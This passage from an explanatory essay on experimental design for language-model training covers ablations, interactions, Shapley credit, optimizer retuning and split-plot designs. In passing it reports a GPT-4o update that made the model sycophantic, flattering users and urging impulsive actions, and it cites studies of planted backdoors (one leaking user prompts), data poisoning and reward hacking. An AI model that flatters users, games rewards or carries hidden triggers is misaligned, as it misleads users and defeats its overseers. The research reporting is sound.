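For two components A and B, adding A to the baseline measures Y₁₀ − Y₀₀, and removing it from the full recipe measures Y₁₁ − Y₀₁. These are the two simple effects of A, so they differ by exactly the interaction. Here are two invented cases:

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Gain from adding either one | Loss from removing either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
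| Redundant | 50 | 60 | 60 | 61 | 10 | 1 |
| Complementary | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 10 |

The redundant components could be two datasets that teach the same skill. If a developer drops both because remove-one ablations show that each contributes little, the score will fall from 61 to 50. The complementary components could be an SFT stage that gets the model to produce its first correct answers and an RL stage that reinforces correct answers. Add-one ablations show no gain from either stage alone, so a developer who keeps only components that help on their own will discard both and never reach a score of 60.

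The separate results don't add up to the total either. The redundant pair gains 11 points together, but the gains from adding each change alone sum to 20, and the losses from removing each one from the pair sum to 2. The complementary pair gains 10 points together, but the separate gains sum to 0 and the separate losses to 20.

With ten components, each either on or off, a developer could measure the effect of component A under 512 combinations of the other nine. An add-one ablation tests one of these combinations, and a remove-one ablation tests another. If adding A to the baseline changes nothing, the developer has shown that A has no effect in that one combination, whereas "A does nothing" is a claim about all 512.

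Claims about which stage caused a behaviour can be wrong for a similar reason. Suppose the scores in the table are rates of some unwanted behaviour, and A and B are an SFT stage and an RL stage. In the complementary case, removing either stage brings the rate back to 50, just as removing either set of number lists eliminates the German backdoor, so the experiment gives no reason to attribute the behaviour to RL rather than SFT. In the redundant case, removing RL lowers the rate by only 1 point. A developer might then conclude that RL contributes little, even though it would raise the rate by 10 points in a pipeline without that SFT stage, which the developer would discover only by removing both stages.

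The wording of published ablations often suggests that they measure a component's effect regardless of the other components. *R^3* (2026) describes an RL method with three modules and assesses the "contribution" of each by removing it. Without the module that replays earlier attempts, accuracy on AIME 2024 falls from 47.5% to 35.6%. This drop is the effect of replay when the other two modules are present, and the effect could be larger or smaller without them.

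The baseline of an add-one ablation matters just as much. He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, trained small models on mathematics with a deliberately simple RL recipe. One model averaged 54.9% over nine benchmarks, compared with 53.1% for ProRL-V2, which used nine training stages and about twice the computation. When they added a penalty for overlong answers, which had helped in an earlier recipe called DAPO, accuracy fell from 55% to 50%. It fell to 45% when they also adopted a more robust answer checker. The DAPO result comes from a separate study with other differences, so the penalty itself may not be interacting with the rest of the recipe. But He and colleagues raise a more general problem: researchers usually test new techniques on baselines that are already complicated, so a technique may help only because it repairs damage from an earlier addition. Architecture has similar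 cases, such as an attention gate that improved a plain model but had almost no average effect across combinations of other changes in Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many small training adjustments independently and then combines them. Each change in this update had looked beneficial alone, but the combination may have made the model more sycophantic. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

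This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no ablations with it. The changes may not have interacted at all. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its deployment process, so each change could have made the model slightly more sycophantic without anyone noticing, and the small effects could have added up. OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before launch and missed the problem.

### Dividing the credit

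The geneticist Lewontin (1974) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that when causes interact, the result cannot be divided into shares due to each one. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall each man built by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin was criticising attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment, but his argument applies equally to ablations of the complementary components above. A has a well-defined effect at each setting of B (0 points without B and 10 with it), but it has no definite share of the 10 points, because all of them require both components.

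A common substitute is to look at many cases and ask how much of the *variation* each cause explains. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which cases happen to be in the sample. Suppose someone surveys a large number of models, half of which have A, and the scores follow the complementary pattern. The share of the variance in scores that each source explains then depends on how many of the models have B:

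| Models with B | A | B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% |

A goes from almost irrelevant to dominant across the rows, even though every row has the same four possible scores. If the effects are additive, however, A's effect in points carries over from one group of models to another.

Lewontin thought that geneticists should study the "norm of reaction", which lists the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. For two training choices, this is a table of four scores, one for each combination of using or omitting each choice. Although researchers can't raise the same person in several environments, a developer can train the same recipe with and without the second choice.

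The Shapley value, from game theory, is a rule for dividing credit anyway. Imagine adding the components one by one in every possible order, and record how much the score rises when A goes in. The Shapley value of A is the average of these rises. With two components there are two orders, so

φ_A = ½ (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + ½ (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁)

Each redundant component gets 5.5 points and each complementary one gets 5. These values sum to the total gains of 11 and 10, which corrects the double counting. Components that contribute equally get equal credit, and a component that never changes the score gets none. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer fixes for a training run.

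However, the rule splits each interaction equally among the components involved, which is a convention and not a finding about the model. In the German backdoor experiment, the clean number lists would receive 36 of the 72 points, the same as the poisoned lists. The value also doesn't show whether components interact. Two redundant components can receive 5.5 points each, just as two independent ones can, but removing one component lowers the score by 1 point in the redundant pair and 5.5 in the independent pair, so a developer deciding what to remove needs the simple effect.

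Shapley values also depend on the reference recipe. Wever and colleagues point out that tuning should get no credit if the reference settings are already the best ones. Their method can also report interactions, with positive numbers for synergy and negative numbers for redundancy, which recovers some of the information lost in the individual values. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires scoring every subset of components, which means 1,024 recipes for ten components.

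### PPO, TRPO and the code around them

A well-known case of misplaced credit comes from reinforcement learning before chatbots. Two algorithms, TRPO and PPO, try to keep each update from changing the model's behaviour too much. TRPO sets an explicit limit, while PPO uses a simpler "clipping" rule in its objective. PPO usually scored higher, and researchers widely credited the clipping. But PPO's standard code also included other changes that the TRPO code lacked, such as rescaled rewards and a falling learning rate.

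In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the code changes. They trained agents to control simulated robots using each algorithm with and without the code changes, and averaged each result over at least 80 agents.

| Task | TRPO, plain | PPO, plain | TRPO with code changes | PPO with code changes |
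|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1,030 | 806 |
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,513 |

The usual comparison was between plain TRPO and PPO with the code changes, which scored 220 points higher on Humanoid. If we start from plain TRPO and switch to PPO first, the switch adds 88 points and the code changes then add 132. If we make the code changes first, they add 444 points and switching to PPO then lowers the score by 224. The Shapley values, which average over the two orders, are −68 for the algorithm and +288 for the code changes, but neither is the effect of a change anyone could actually make.

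The reversal on Humanoid is too large to be noise, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either comparison of the algorithms. But tuning could explain part of it, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of code changes for TRPO and used the standard ones for PPO. They also gave TRPO an additional change that didn't apply to PPO. A broader and safer finding is that the largest effect of the code changes exceeded the largest effect of the algorithm on all three tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the implementation is part of the algorithm.

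### The retuning problem

Holding everything else fixed sounds fair, but a fixed setting may suit one arm of the comparison better than the other. Imagine two optimizers with the following scores:

| | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old optimizer | 60 | 52 |
| New optimizer | 57 | 64 |

The new optimizer is 3 points worse at the low rate and 12 points better at the high rate. If each uses its own best rate, it is 4 points better. Writing h for the settings that a developer could retune, and h₀ for the fixed ones, the two kinds of comparison are

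effect at fixed settings = Y(a₁, h₀) − Y(a₀, h₀)

effect after retuning = max_h Y(a₁, h) − max_h Y(a₀, h)

If h₀ is the best setting for the baseline a₀, then the last terms are equal and the fixed comparison can never exceed the retuned one. A learning rate tuned for the baseline therefore favours the baseline. Settings that suit the new method and hurt the baseline's performance have the opposite effect.

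In research on optimizers, the bias has often favoured the new method. Many papers claimed that their optimizer trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Speed here is measured by the amount of data needed to reach a given loss. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that many of these papers had taken AdamW's learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. When they tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, the best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with about 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

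Giving both optimizers the same settings can still make the comparison unfair. For weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, the best value was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Wen and colleagues report that even slight departures from an optimizer's best learning rate could change the ranking. Retuning also doesn't guarantee that a result will hold generally, since the fall from 1.4 to 1.1 happened with tuned settings at both sizes.

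Comparisons of training data can mislead in the same way. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that dataset rankings depend more on the learning rate than on other major settings, such as batch size. Retuning for every dataset would take a lot of compute, so the researchers recommend training the small test models at a very low learning rate. Performance at such rates correlates with performance after full tuning, they argue, because small steps reduce the higher-order interactions that confound the comparison.

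A safety test at one fixed setting can mislead too. Because Gemma learned the German backdoor only with AdamW, a developer who tested the poisoned data with plain gradient descent would have approved it. The settings that matter for safety are the ones the developer will use. If those can vary, the worst result among them may matter more than the result at the settings with the best benchmark score.

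### When one factor at a time is enough

Statisticians have long discouraged changing one factor at a time. *One-Factor-at-a-Time Versus Designed Experiments* (Czitrom, 1999) argues that varying factors together is more efficient whenever there are two or more to study. If a developer has seven on-off choices and enough compute for eight runs, changing each choice separately gives a baseline and seven variants, so each effect is estimated from only two runs. A balanced set of eight combinations has every choice on in four runs and off in the other four, so all eight runs help to estimate every effect. Each estimate then has a quarter of the variance it would have under the one-factor plan, which would need 32 runs to match that precision.

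This argument is about estimating effects, but a developer may only want a better model. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer studied an adaptive version of the one-factor method in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* (2003). The experimenter changes one factor, keeps the change if the result improves, and tests the next factor from there. They simulated this search on 66 outcomes from 27 published engineering experiments that had tested every combination, and compared it with small balanced designs with the same number of runs. On average, the adaptive search found larger improvements when noise was less than a quarter the size of the factor effects, or when interactions made up more than a quarter of those effects.

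Frey (2008), in *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems*, gives the average results as percentages of the largest possible improvement:

| Interactions | Adaptive, no noise | Balanced, no noise | Adaptive, noise as large as the effects | Balanced, noise as large as the effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100% | 99% | 69% | 75% |
| Moderate | 96% | 90% | 64% | 70% |
| Strong | 86% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
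| Dominant | 80% | 39% | 59% | 35% |

Surprisingly, the adaptive one-factor method has its greatest advantage over small balanced designs when interactions are strong. With a small balanced design, the experimenter picks the level of each factor that does best on average and assumes that these levels will work well together. The one-factor method tests each change together with the changes already kept, so it can benefit from an interaction without estimating it. Larger factorial designs that estimate interactions would be harder to beat.

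The adaptive search can still get stuck. In the complementary case, it stays at 50 if it starts with neither component, but it reaches 60 from any of the other three starting points. Frey and colleagues started their searches at random, while a developer usually starts from the current recipe. Wen and colleagues themselves tuned their optimizers with an adaptive one-factor search, going through the settings repeatedly until no single change reduced the loss by more than 0.003. This guarantees only that no single change among the values tested would help much, and changing two settings at once might still reduce the loss further.

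Another argument for one-factor experiments is that they take less compute. If each run takes 16,000 GPU-hours, training the full recipe and then removing each of its ten components in turn takes 176,000 GPU-hours. Training all 1,024 combinations would take 16.4 million. Most of those runs might also be uninformative if only a few choices matter and interactions are small. Wever and colleagues found some support for this in benchmarks of hyperparameter tuning, where the effects of single settings and small groups of settings explained most of the improvement. But those small groups include pairs, so the finding doesn't justify ignoring interactions between two choices. It also concerns predictive performance, not safety.

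Whether a one-factor result is sufficient depends on how the developer will use it. If the recipe, model size and settings will stay the same, interactions are irrelevant because the measured simple effect is the one that matters. If other choices will change, the effect keeps its sign as long as their combined interactions with it are smaller than the effect itself. For example, a 5-point gain remains a gain if the changes together reduce it by less than 5 points. Comparing two methods at their best also requires tuning both properly.

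The effect must also be large compared with run-to-run noise. The statistician Cuthbert Daniel suggested that scientists who learn a lot from single runs must be studying effects at least three or four times as large as their random error. In the small pretraining runs with a standard deviation of 0.0082, the difference in loss would need to be at least about 0.025 to 0.033.

Daniel (1973) also recommended adding a few runs to a one-factor plan to separate the effects of single factors from interactions. For a developer, the most useful extra run is often the full combination. Assuming additivity, the gains from add-one ablations predict that it will score 70 in the redundant case and 50 in the complementary one. The actual scores are 61 and 60, so the components interact in both cases. With three or more components, a correct prediction is weaker evidence that there are no interactions,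 because positive and negative ones can cancel out.

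## Factorial experiments on training choices

Comparing the combined effect of all the training choices with the sum of their individual effects can show that some choices interact, but not which ones. A factorial experiment can identify them because models are trained with many combinations of the choices. A full factorial experiment uses every combination, so k choices with two levels each need 2ᵏ runs.

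### How every run informs every effect

Suppose a developer wants to compare two pretraining mixes (A), two SFT datasets (B) and two rewards for RL (C). We code the old level of each choice as −1 and the new level as +1. The scores below are invented:

| A: mix | B: SFT data | C: reward | B × C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 56 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 60 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 58 |
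| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 62 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 54 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 58 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 64 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 68 |

The contrast for a column is the average score where the column is +1 minus the average where it is −1. For A this is 62 − 58 = 4 points, and for B and C it is 6 and 2 points. These three contrasts are the main effects of the choices.

The B × C column, the product of the two columns before it, has a contrast of 4, which is half the interaction as defined earlier. The new reward adds 6 points with the new SFT data and subtracts 2 with the old, so its effect changes by 8. Its main effect of +2 is the average of these two effects and doesn't show that they have opposite signs. The other products (AB, AC and ABC) all have contrasts of zero in this example.

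Every contrast uses all eight scores, and only the signs differ. The columns are balanced against each other, so that, for example, two of the four runs with each pretraining mix use the new SFT data and two use the old. The effect of the SFT data therefore cancels when we compare the mixes. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, a contrast from N runs has a standard error of 2σ/√N, whether it measures the effect of one choice or an interaction among several.

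### Running half of the combinations

If eight runs are too expensive, the developer could run only the four in which A × B × C = +1. Those four runs score 60, 58, 54 and 68. The contrast for the pretraining mix is then (60 + 68)/2 − (58 + 54)/2 = 8 points, twice the true value.

The error comes from the interaction between the other two choices. In these four runs the A column is identical to the B × C column, so the contrast is the sum of the two effects, 4 + 4 = 8, which is twice the actual benefit of the new mix. In the other four runs the columns have opposite signs, so the contrast is 4 − 4 = 0 and the new mix appears to have no benefit. Repeating either half with more seeds would make its estimate more precise but would not remove the error. With both halves, the developer can average 8 and 0 to recover the effect of A, and take half their difference to recover B × C.

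*Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an extreme case of aliasing, where every run at 250° uses 1.0% of a catalyst and every run at 200° uses 1.5%. The experiment then can't separate the effect of temperature from the effect of the catalyst.

To list the aliases of any half fraction, start from the product that is fixed at +1 and multiply both sides by the effect of interest. Any column times itself is +1, so ABC = +1 gives A = BC, B = AC and C = AB. The number of letters in the fixed product is the resolution of the half fraction, written as a Roman numeral. A higher resolution means that the important effects share their columns with more complicated ones:

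| Resolution | Fixed product | A single choice shares its column with | A pair shares its column with |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | ABC | a pair | a single choice |
| IV | ABCD | a triple | another pair |
| V | ABCDE | four choices together | a triple |

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used a resolution IV fractional design to test four components of an AI agent, in an experiment that involved no training. After testing eight combinations, the researchers also ran a ninth because the main effects predicted it would be the best. This is a sensible precaution with any fractional design, since the best combination may not be among those tested.

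### Five ingredients in a small language model

In November 2026 Sengupta applied a resolution V design to pretraining. The baseline was a language model with 51.5 million parameters. Sengupta could switch five published improvements on or off:

| Switch | Change | Average effect on loss |
|---|---|---|
| E: experts | Replaces most feed-forward layers with 32 small networks, of which each token uses three, plus one that is always active | −0.098 |
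| M: Muon | Replaces the AdamW optimizer for the main weight matrices | −0.051 |
| H: hybrid | Replaces six of the eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running memory | −0.037 |
| S: extra normalisation | Also rescales the output of each sub-layer | −0.019 |
| G: gate | Adds a gate to the output of attention and narrows other layers to pay for it | +0.002 |

The loss is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and lower is better. The experts' 0.098-nat reduction in loss corresponds to about 9% lower perplexity.

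Sengupta ran 16 of the 32 combinations in the full factorial, training each with two seeds. These were the combinations with one, three or five switches on, for which the product GMSEH is +1. Each run used about 300 million tokens. The combination with all five switches on had the lowest loss at both seeds.

The interactions were smaller than the main gains. The largest pairwise contrast was +0.012 nats, between Muon and the hybrid. A contrast is half an interaction, so each changes the other's benefit by about 0.024 nats. Sengupta had set 0.02 nats in advance as the smallest contrast that would matter in practice, and concludes that the gains mostly combine.

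That conclusion fits the large effects better than the small ones. If the contrast is due to the interaction between Muon and the hybrid, Muon lowers the loss by 0.063 nats without the hybrid and by 0.038 with it. But the hybrid's benefit falls by half, from 0.049 without Muon to 0.024 with it. Extra normalisation depends even more on whether the model has experts. Its contrast with the experts is −0.011, so it lowers the loss by about 0.008 in models without experts and by 0.031 in models with them. A developer who tested it on a model without experts would see about a quarter of the benefit it gives in a model with them.

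The gate results show most clearly how one-factor tests can mislead. Adding only the gate to the plain baseline lowered the loss by 0.019 nats, as much as extra normalisation did on average. Across the 16 combinations, the gate's average effect was slightly harmful and too small to distinguish from zero. This doesn't show that the best recipe should omit the gate, because the combination with the gate off and the other four switches on was not among the 16.

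### What aliasing leaves open

The study can't separate each two-way interaction from a corresponding three-way interaction, because the same contrast estimates both. For example, the contrast for the interaction between Muon and the hybrid is also the contrast for the interaction among the gate, extra normalisation and experts. Sengupta's interpretation holds only if the three-way interactions are negligible, and the second seed can't test whether they are.

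The gate allows a rough check. If only single effects and pairs matter, the gate's effect with everything else off should equal its own contrast minus its four pairwise contrasts. For the first seed this is

0.0021 − (0.0108 − 0.0073 − 0.0063 + 0.0042) = +0.0007

The measured effect was −0.019. The gap of 0.02 nats is nearly four standard errors, based on the variation between repeated runs, so the 16 interactions among three or more switches probably add up to a nonzero effect at the baseline. Each could still be small, and the check depends on a single baseline run. But the gap is a reason to treat the pairwise contrasts of about 0.01 as provisional until someone trains the other 16 combinations.

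### Estimating the noise

Sixteen runs with one seed give 15 contrasts and an overall average, leaving no data to estimate noise separately. Lenth's method estimates noise from the contrasts themselves by assuming that most effects are zero, so that the typical contrast is pure noise. For the first seed, the median size of the 15 contrasts is 0.0094, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.0141. The method then discards contrasts larger than 2.5 times this value, which removes those for the experts, Muon and the hybrid. The median size of the other 12 is 0.0068, and multiplying by 1.5 again gives a standard error of 0.0102. This implies that single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.020 nats.

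The repeated runs gave an estimate of 0.0036, less than a fifth of Lenth's. Lenth's method assumes that most small contrasts are noise, but many of these were real. By Lenth's estimate, only the three largest effects stood out from noise. With the estimate from repeated runs, the margin of error for a two-seed average fell to ±0.0043, and extra normalisation and six pairwise contrasts stood out too. The interaction contrasts from the two seeds had a correlation of 0.94, which would be very unlikely if they were noise.

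The noise estimate is uncertain. The standard deviation of 0.0082 in *Pre-training under infinite compute* came from a larger model trained on somewhat less data. If Sengupta's runs were that noisy, the margin would be about ±0.010 and only three pairwise contrasts would remain outside it.

The study tested only one small model size, on one dataset with sequences of 1,024 tokens, and measured only the loss. The versions with experts have about 161 million parameters in total, three times as many as the baseline, so some of their gain may come from size. Sengupta tuned one learning rate for each optimizer but didn't retune it for each architecture, so the retuning problem remains. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of new optimizers shrank with scale, and the interactions could also change with scale.

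### Larger grids

In *ATMA*, Akbar (2026) ran a full factorial experiment with 120 combinations of three kinds of attention, five regularisers, and three on-off choices. Each model had about 370 million parameters and trained on about a billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. Akbar then tested whether the models could retrieve a short string from a text of 64,000 tokens.

One of the on-off choices was a recurrent memory, which keeps a compressed record of earlier text. Its effect on retrieval accuracy depended heavily on the kind of attention. With Akbar's new Polar attention, memory raised accuracy by 47.8 points on average and helped in all 20 matched pairs of models. With NoPE, which provides no explicit position information, the average gain was 4.6 points and only 11 of the 20 pairs improved. With RoPE, the common method of encoding position by rotation, every model scored zero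 with or without memory.

Zero is a floor, so retrieval scores can't show whether memory did anything for RoPE. Other measurements of the same models can. Each cell below gives the result without memory and then with it, for the plain recipe:

| Attention | Loss on ordinary validation text | Retrieval at 64,000 tokens | Loss on documents joined to 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar | 3.323 → 3.169 | 0% → 92.5% | 5.68 → 3.13 |
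| NoPE | 3.224 → 3.140 | 1.3% → 16.3% | 6.68 → 3.23 |
| RoPE | 3.159 → 3.145 | 0% → 0% | 5.21 → 3.57 |

Memory clearly helped RoPE on long documents. Polar gained the most in retrieval, but NoPE gained the most in the last column. So attention and memory interact on all three measures, but which type of attention gains the most from memory depends on the measure. The Polar row also overstates Polar's advantage, because its recipe had the largest retrieval gain of the 20.

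Akbar trained each combination once. This hardly matters for Polar, since 20 gains out of 20 could not plausibly be luck. For NoPE, the changes ranged from −15 to +21 points, and without repeats we can't tell whether they reflect noise or further interactions. Noise may well be large on long texts. Three longer NoPE runs ended with nearly identical losses on short text (2.813 to 2.816), but their losses at 256,000 tokens were 10.77, 9.90 and 4.07. These runs also differed in hardware or batch settings, so the seed may not be the only cause.

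*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared three ways of selecting pretraining data across two data sources and two scales. It ran each combination with three seeds, for a total of 36 runs. The same method performed best for every combination of source and scale and with every seed, so its advantage didn't reverse with source or scale. The seeds changed the initial parameters and the shuffling but not the selected data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results would vary if the data were selected again.

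At larger scales, running even a second seed can take too much compute. The 3-billion-parameter runs in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* used about 1.07 trillion tokens in total, so the researchers repeated only the configuration most important to their conclusions. This saves compute and is a reasonable compromise if the other configurations are about equally noisy.

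None of these grids measured safety. Adding safety tests would take little extra work, because a developer can run them on models that already exist. The same contrasts would show whether a combination that improves capability also increases compliance with harmful requests. To test behaviour that appears only after post-training, the developer would first have to put every model through the same later stages.

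### How many runs an interaction needs

Suppose N runs are divided equally among the four combinations of two choices. The main effect of A is the difference between two averages of N/2 runs each, so its variance is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

The interaction combines four averages of N/4 runs each, and its variance is

4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N

The standard error of the interaction is therefore twice that of the main effect. Detecting the interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting the main effect if the two are the same size, and 16 times as many if the interaction is half as large. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers half as large a reasonable default. Under that assumption, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. When it does detect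 the interaction, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large.

An experiment needs about 125σ²/I² runs in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size I, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. If σ is 5 points, detecting a 5-point interaction takes 125 runs and detecting a 2.5-point interaction takes 500, compared with 32 for a 5-point main effect.

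*Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, argues that interactions are often as easy to detect as main effects. In its simulations, both factors are coded symmetrically, as in the table of eight runs above, and power is about 35% for each main effect and for the interaction.

The two arguments use the same mathematics but assume different interaction sizes. The simulations set the interaction contrast equal in size to the main effects. The contrast is half the interaction, so the interaction was twice as large as the main effect. This happens when one choice has an effect at only one level of the other, as with the German backdoor. Gelman agrees that such cases need no extra runs. The factor of 16 applies when a choice helps at both levels of the other, but by moderately different amounts.

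Whether an experiment can detect an interaction depends as much on the noise in the outcome as on the size of the interaction. At Sengupta's noise level, four runs would be enough to detect an interaction of 0.024 nats. Scores after fine-tuning are often much noisier, so a developer could have enough runs to find interactions in pretraining loss but far too few to find equally important ones in harmful behaviour.

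### Branching from shared checkpoints

For the first example, a developer can pretrain one model on each mix, fine-tune each model separately on the two SFT datasets, and train each of the four results separately with the two rewards. This takes two pretraining runs, four SFT runs and eight RL runs, whereas training eight complete pipelines would mean pretraining on each mix four times. This design covers only one order of the stages, and every other order would need new branches.

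A branched design can save a lot of training time. Olmo 3 took about 47 days to train the base model and about 9 for everything after it. At those timings, eight separate pipelines would take 448 days of training, while a branched design would take at most 166.

Statisticians call this arrangement a split-plot design. The name comes from farming experiments where a whole field has to get the same irrigation, but parts of it can get different fertilisers. According to Jones and Nachtsheim's *Split-Plot Designs*, many industrial experimenters use this structure without noticing and analyse their results as if every run were independent.

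Eight final models look like eight observations, four for each pretraining mix. But the four models in each group share one pretraining run, and any luck in that run affects all four. The comparison between mixes therefore rests on two independent runs. Write σ_P² for the variance between pretraining runs of the same mix and σ_B² for the variance added by later training. With p pretraining runs per mix and m independent branches from each, the variance of the estimated effect of the mix is

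2(σ_P² + σ_B²/m)/p

Adding branches shrinks only the second term. With one pretraining run per mix, the variance can't fall below 2σ_P², and the developer can't estimate σ_P².

The pretraining seed can affect how well a fine-tuned model generalises more than the fine-tuning seed does. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) took models from seven pretraining seeds and fine-tuned each with 14 seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well the 98 fine-tuned models generalised. Because models with the same pretraining seed performed so similarly, the 98 models provide about as much information on the average outcome as eight independent ones. In a repeat with 43 pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds, the pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance.

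The researchers also combined the initial parameters from each of ten seeds with the data order from each of the other nine. Three of the original pairings scored between 0.30 and 0.41. But the best pairing's initial parameters averaged only 0.15 with other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with other initial parameters. Good results seem to depend on an interaction between initial parameters and data order, although the researchers ran each pairing only once.

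Branching makes the effects of later choices easier to measure. The runs on both SFT datasets start from the same checkpoint, so random variation from pretraining cancels out of the comparison, as long as it shifts both results equally. This also makes the interaction between pretraining mix and SFT data easier to measure. Jones and Nachtsheim cite a proof that, with one hard-to-change factor, a split-plot design estimates every effect except that factor's main effect more precisely than independent runs do.

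The assumption of equal shifts may fail in language models because a pretraining seed could change how strongly a model responds to one SFT dataset. With a single pretraining run per mix, the developer would attribute a difference in how the two base models respond to the mixes, when it might come from the seeds. Only repeated pretraining runs of each mix with different seeds can separate the two explanations.

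Ignoring the structure can reverse the conclusions. In an experiment on rust-resistant coatings for steel, resetting the furnace was slow, so the engineers heated four coated bars together each time. The figures below are p-values, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect:

| Effect | Treating all bars as independent | Allowing for shared furnace runs |
|---|---|---|
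| Furnace temperature | 0.003 | 0.209 |
| Coating | 0.386 | 0.002 |
| Interaction | 0.852 | 0.024 |

The wrong analysis detects an effect of temperature but misses the coating's effect and its interaction with temperature. A developer who treats eight branched models as independent risks the same mistake, since pretraining corresponds to the furnace.

Each trained model is only one observation of its training condition, even if it is tested on thousands of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found that the variation between training runs was about twice the error usually quoted, which covers only the sampling of questions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a safety study of models that learned to reward-hack, first pooled its evaluation scores and then repeated the analysis with each RL run as one observation. With four or five runs per condition, the lowest p-value its permutation test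 could give was 0.008, which the main comparisons reached.

By the same reasoning, two pretraining runs per mix can establish little. Four runs can be divided between two mixes, two to each, in six ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/6, or 0.33, regardless of how many branches are trained from each run. A developer with fewer runs needs outside knowledge of σ_P, perhaps from smaller models, to draw any conclusion about the effect of the mix.

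### Many experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduce the number of training runs further by combining many experiments in one. They ran ten experiments while training a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on 210 billion tokens, nine by changing the training text and one by adding noise to the model's inputs. One experiment planted a backdoor that leaks the user's prompt, another added facts about fictional entities, and others studied memorisation or benchmark contamination. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk compared the resulting model with one that had the same initial parameters and was trained on the same data without these changes.

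The results matched those of earlier studies that used separate runs. For example, the backdoor worked, and repeating benchmark questions 144 times inflated accuracy by 19 points. General performance barely changed. Accuracy on held-out benchmark questions was 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the model without experiments.

The method relies on the experiments not interacting. Bordt and Pawelczyk define an experiment as independent if its outcome has the same distribution regardless of which other experiments are present. The main run tests each experiment with only one of the 512 possible combinations of the other experiments.

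To check in advance whether experiments interfere with each other, Bordt and Pawelczyk continue training from an existing checkpoint for 100 steps with data from one experiment, then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeat this for each experiment and once with all of them together. The test can detect overlap, since training on answers to ARC-Easy, a science quiz, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant effect of any of their own experiments on another's outcome, and results were similar for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

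However, this test doesn't measure interactions. Training on experiment j alone shows whether j changes outcome i, which is a simple effect. Separate tests of this kind would have missed the German backdoor, which needed both sets of lists. Only the run that combined all the experiments could have revealed it, and several interactions might cancel out in that run. A short test can also miss interference that builds up slowly. One experiment, on whether a model can complete texts that weren't in its training data, couldn't be tested this way because the checkpoint had already been trained on those texts.

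A single run also has only one training seed. Bordt and Pawelczyk judge their results against fluctuations over 2,000 steps of ordinary training, which don't include differences between seeds. This matters less when the experiment randomises texts within the run. Their memorisation test randomly assigned thousands of conversations to different conditions, so it has thousands of units even in one model. But a backdoor or a change in general behaviour is a property of the whole model, so one run provides only one observation of it.

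The method therefore suits small changes with separate, specific outcomes, as Bordt and Pawelczyk advise. It works poorly for two safety interventions that both affect refusals, where interference is most likely. A developer able to do several runs could switch the experiments on and off in a fractional factorial pattern, which would repeat each experiment and directly test some of the interactions.

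## How pretraining data changes what later training does

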